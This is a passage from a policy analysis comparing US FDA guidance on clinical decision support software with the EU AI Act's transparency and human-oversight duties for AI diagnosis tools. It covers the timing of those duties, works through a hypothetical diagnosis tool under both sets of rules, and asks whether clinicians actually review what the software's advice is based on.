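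| Ranked list with a probability for each diagnosis | Device on a literal reading | No direct answer, but probably no enforcement |

The last entry is an inference. In another example from the 2026 guidance, the FDA won't enforce its rules against software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and that may show only one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The example doesn't mention percentages, but it would be odd for the FDA to object to a list of five probabilities when it tolerates a single risk score. This software is still legally a device, so its maker has less protection than if the law excluded it.

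Lawyers who advise the industry had objected to both 2022 rules. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argued that the restrictions on probabilities and single options went beyond the statute. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports the complaint that developers had to invent choices even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best option. That complaint is fair, because adding four implausible diagnoses to a nearly certain one doesn't make the advice safer.

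FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls it "a bit confusing" that, under the revision, a single output still fails the criterion but may escape enforcement. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate".

### The EU's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A diagnosis tool is high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnostic decisions, such as Prof. Valmed, a class IIb device. The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that lets a professional review the basis for its recommendations.

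Article 13 of the AI Act, on transparency, requires the maker to design the system so that users can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known limitations and the input data it needs.

Article 14 deals with human oversight. The maker has to enable the people overseeing the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do
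- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system.

Article 26 covers organizations that use the system, such as hospitals. They must follow its instructions, monitor it, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

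Letting doctors disregard the output is easy, because they can ignore any diagnosis list. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specifically require that doctors be able to correct a finding and have the tool recalculate. Making doctors aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since flawed recommendations appeared to mislead even physicians trained in AI.

### When the EU duties apply

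Hospitals and makers don't yet have to comply with these three articles. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the part of the Act containing the three articles will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* lists medical devices in the August 2028 group, so this is the date for most diagnosis tools, a year later than originally planned. The delay allows time to prepare standards and support measures, according to the European Parliament's summary.

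Medical device law already applies and will continue to apply alongside the AI Act, but the duties for medical devices could still change. According to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, the European Commission can now limit the AI Act's requirements where product-specific laws already contain similar duties for AI.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment is mostly cosmetic because it only delays the Act's demands on high-risk systems and leaves them excessive. If the duties are worthwhile, the delay is also bad for patients, because hospitals can use diagnosis tools for longer before the duties apply.

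### One tool under both sets of rules

Suppose a doctor enters a breathless patient's symptoms, vital signs, blood results and the radiologist's written report on the chest X-ray into a hypothetical tool. The tool shows pulmonary embolism at 40%, pneumonia at 25%, heart failure at 12%, pericarditis at 8%, a strained chest wall at 5% and anything else at 10%.

In the US, the tool meets the first two criteria because it uses the X-ray report, not the image. If it analyzed the image, the FDA would treat it as a device even if the list were identical. It probably meets the third criterion under the 2026 guidance, even though it gives percentages. To meet the fourth, it should show which findings it used and which mattered most, state that the D-dimer result is missing, and describe how well it performed in similar patients.

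The fourth criterion also depends on how urgent the decision is, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. One of its examples of a device is software that looks for possible heart attacks using written ECG reports and blood results. An embolism can kill within hours, so a maker who sells the invented tool to emergency departments might have to treat it as a device. A maker who sells it only for breathlessness that has lasted for months has a better case for exemption.

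The boundary for urgency is unclear because the FDA has given no cut-off in hours. It said in both 2022 and 2026 that use in emergency or acute care doesn't automatically make software a device. BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that lawyer Brad Thompson objected to the 2022 test for urgency because it wasn't in the statute and restricted both developers and physicians. The FDA has since moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth.

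The EU treats the tool as a medical device in either setting, whether or not it shows percentages. Because missing an embolism can be fatal, the tool could fall into one of the higher risk classes. From August 2028, its maker will have to help doctors interpret the 40%, and the hospital will have to give whoever oversees the tool suitable training and the authority to reject its output. But neither the medical device rules nor the 2028 requirements specifically require the screen to show that the probability of embolism was 20% before the latest finding.

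### Will clinicians review the basis?

Regulators have good reasons to focus on what a clinician can review, since even a careful doctor would have little to check without information from the maker. An FDA official explained at the 2022 webinar that Congress had recognized some digital health products as low risk. Another official noted that the agency doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, so it can ask a maker to supply information but can't make a doctor read it.

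However, the US criterion depends on what the maker intends doctors to be able to do, whether or not they do it. When asked at the 2026 town hall what evidence would show that professionals could adequately review the basis for a recommendation, the official said the FDA had no specific recommendations but might request information on usability testing if it had doubts. A maker could therefore put a thorough explanation behind a button that hardly anyone presses and still reasonably claim to meet the criterion.

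The experiments described earlier give little reason to assume that doctors will press a button to see an explanation. Some clinicians in the AMIE clinic study had no time to read even AMIE's summary, and the ALLIANCE doctors worked too fast with Prof. Valmed to check many of its references. Even explanations shown directly to clinicians didn't clearly protect them from being misled by the biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

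The FDA also had little evidence for its original preference for lists. In its 2022 guidance, it claimed that people accept a single answer more readily than a list, citing only a 2004 conference paper on automation bias in urgent decisions. The later radiology experiment suggests the opposite, since a differential diagnosis made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The FDA dropped the claim about single answers in 2026 but still cites the 2004 paper for the effect of urgency.

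A usability test could check the assumption directly. Clinicians would use the tool at normal working speed on cases that include some of its real errors, and the maker would report how many wrong diagnoses they corrected and how many right ones they changed to wrong ones. In the EU, makers could use the same test to show that doctors can oversee the tool effectively.
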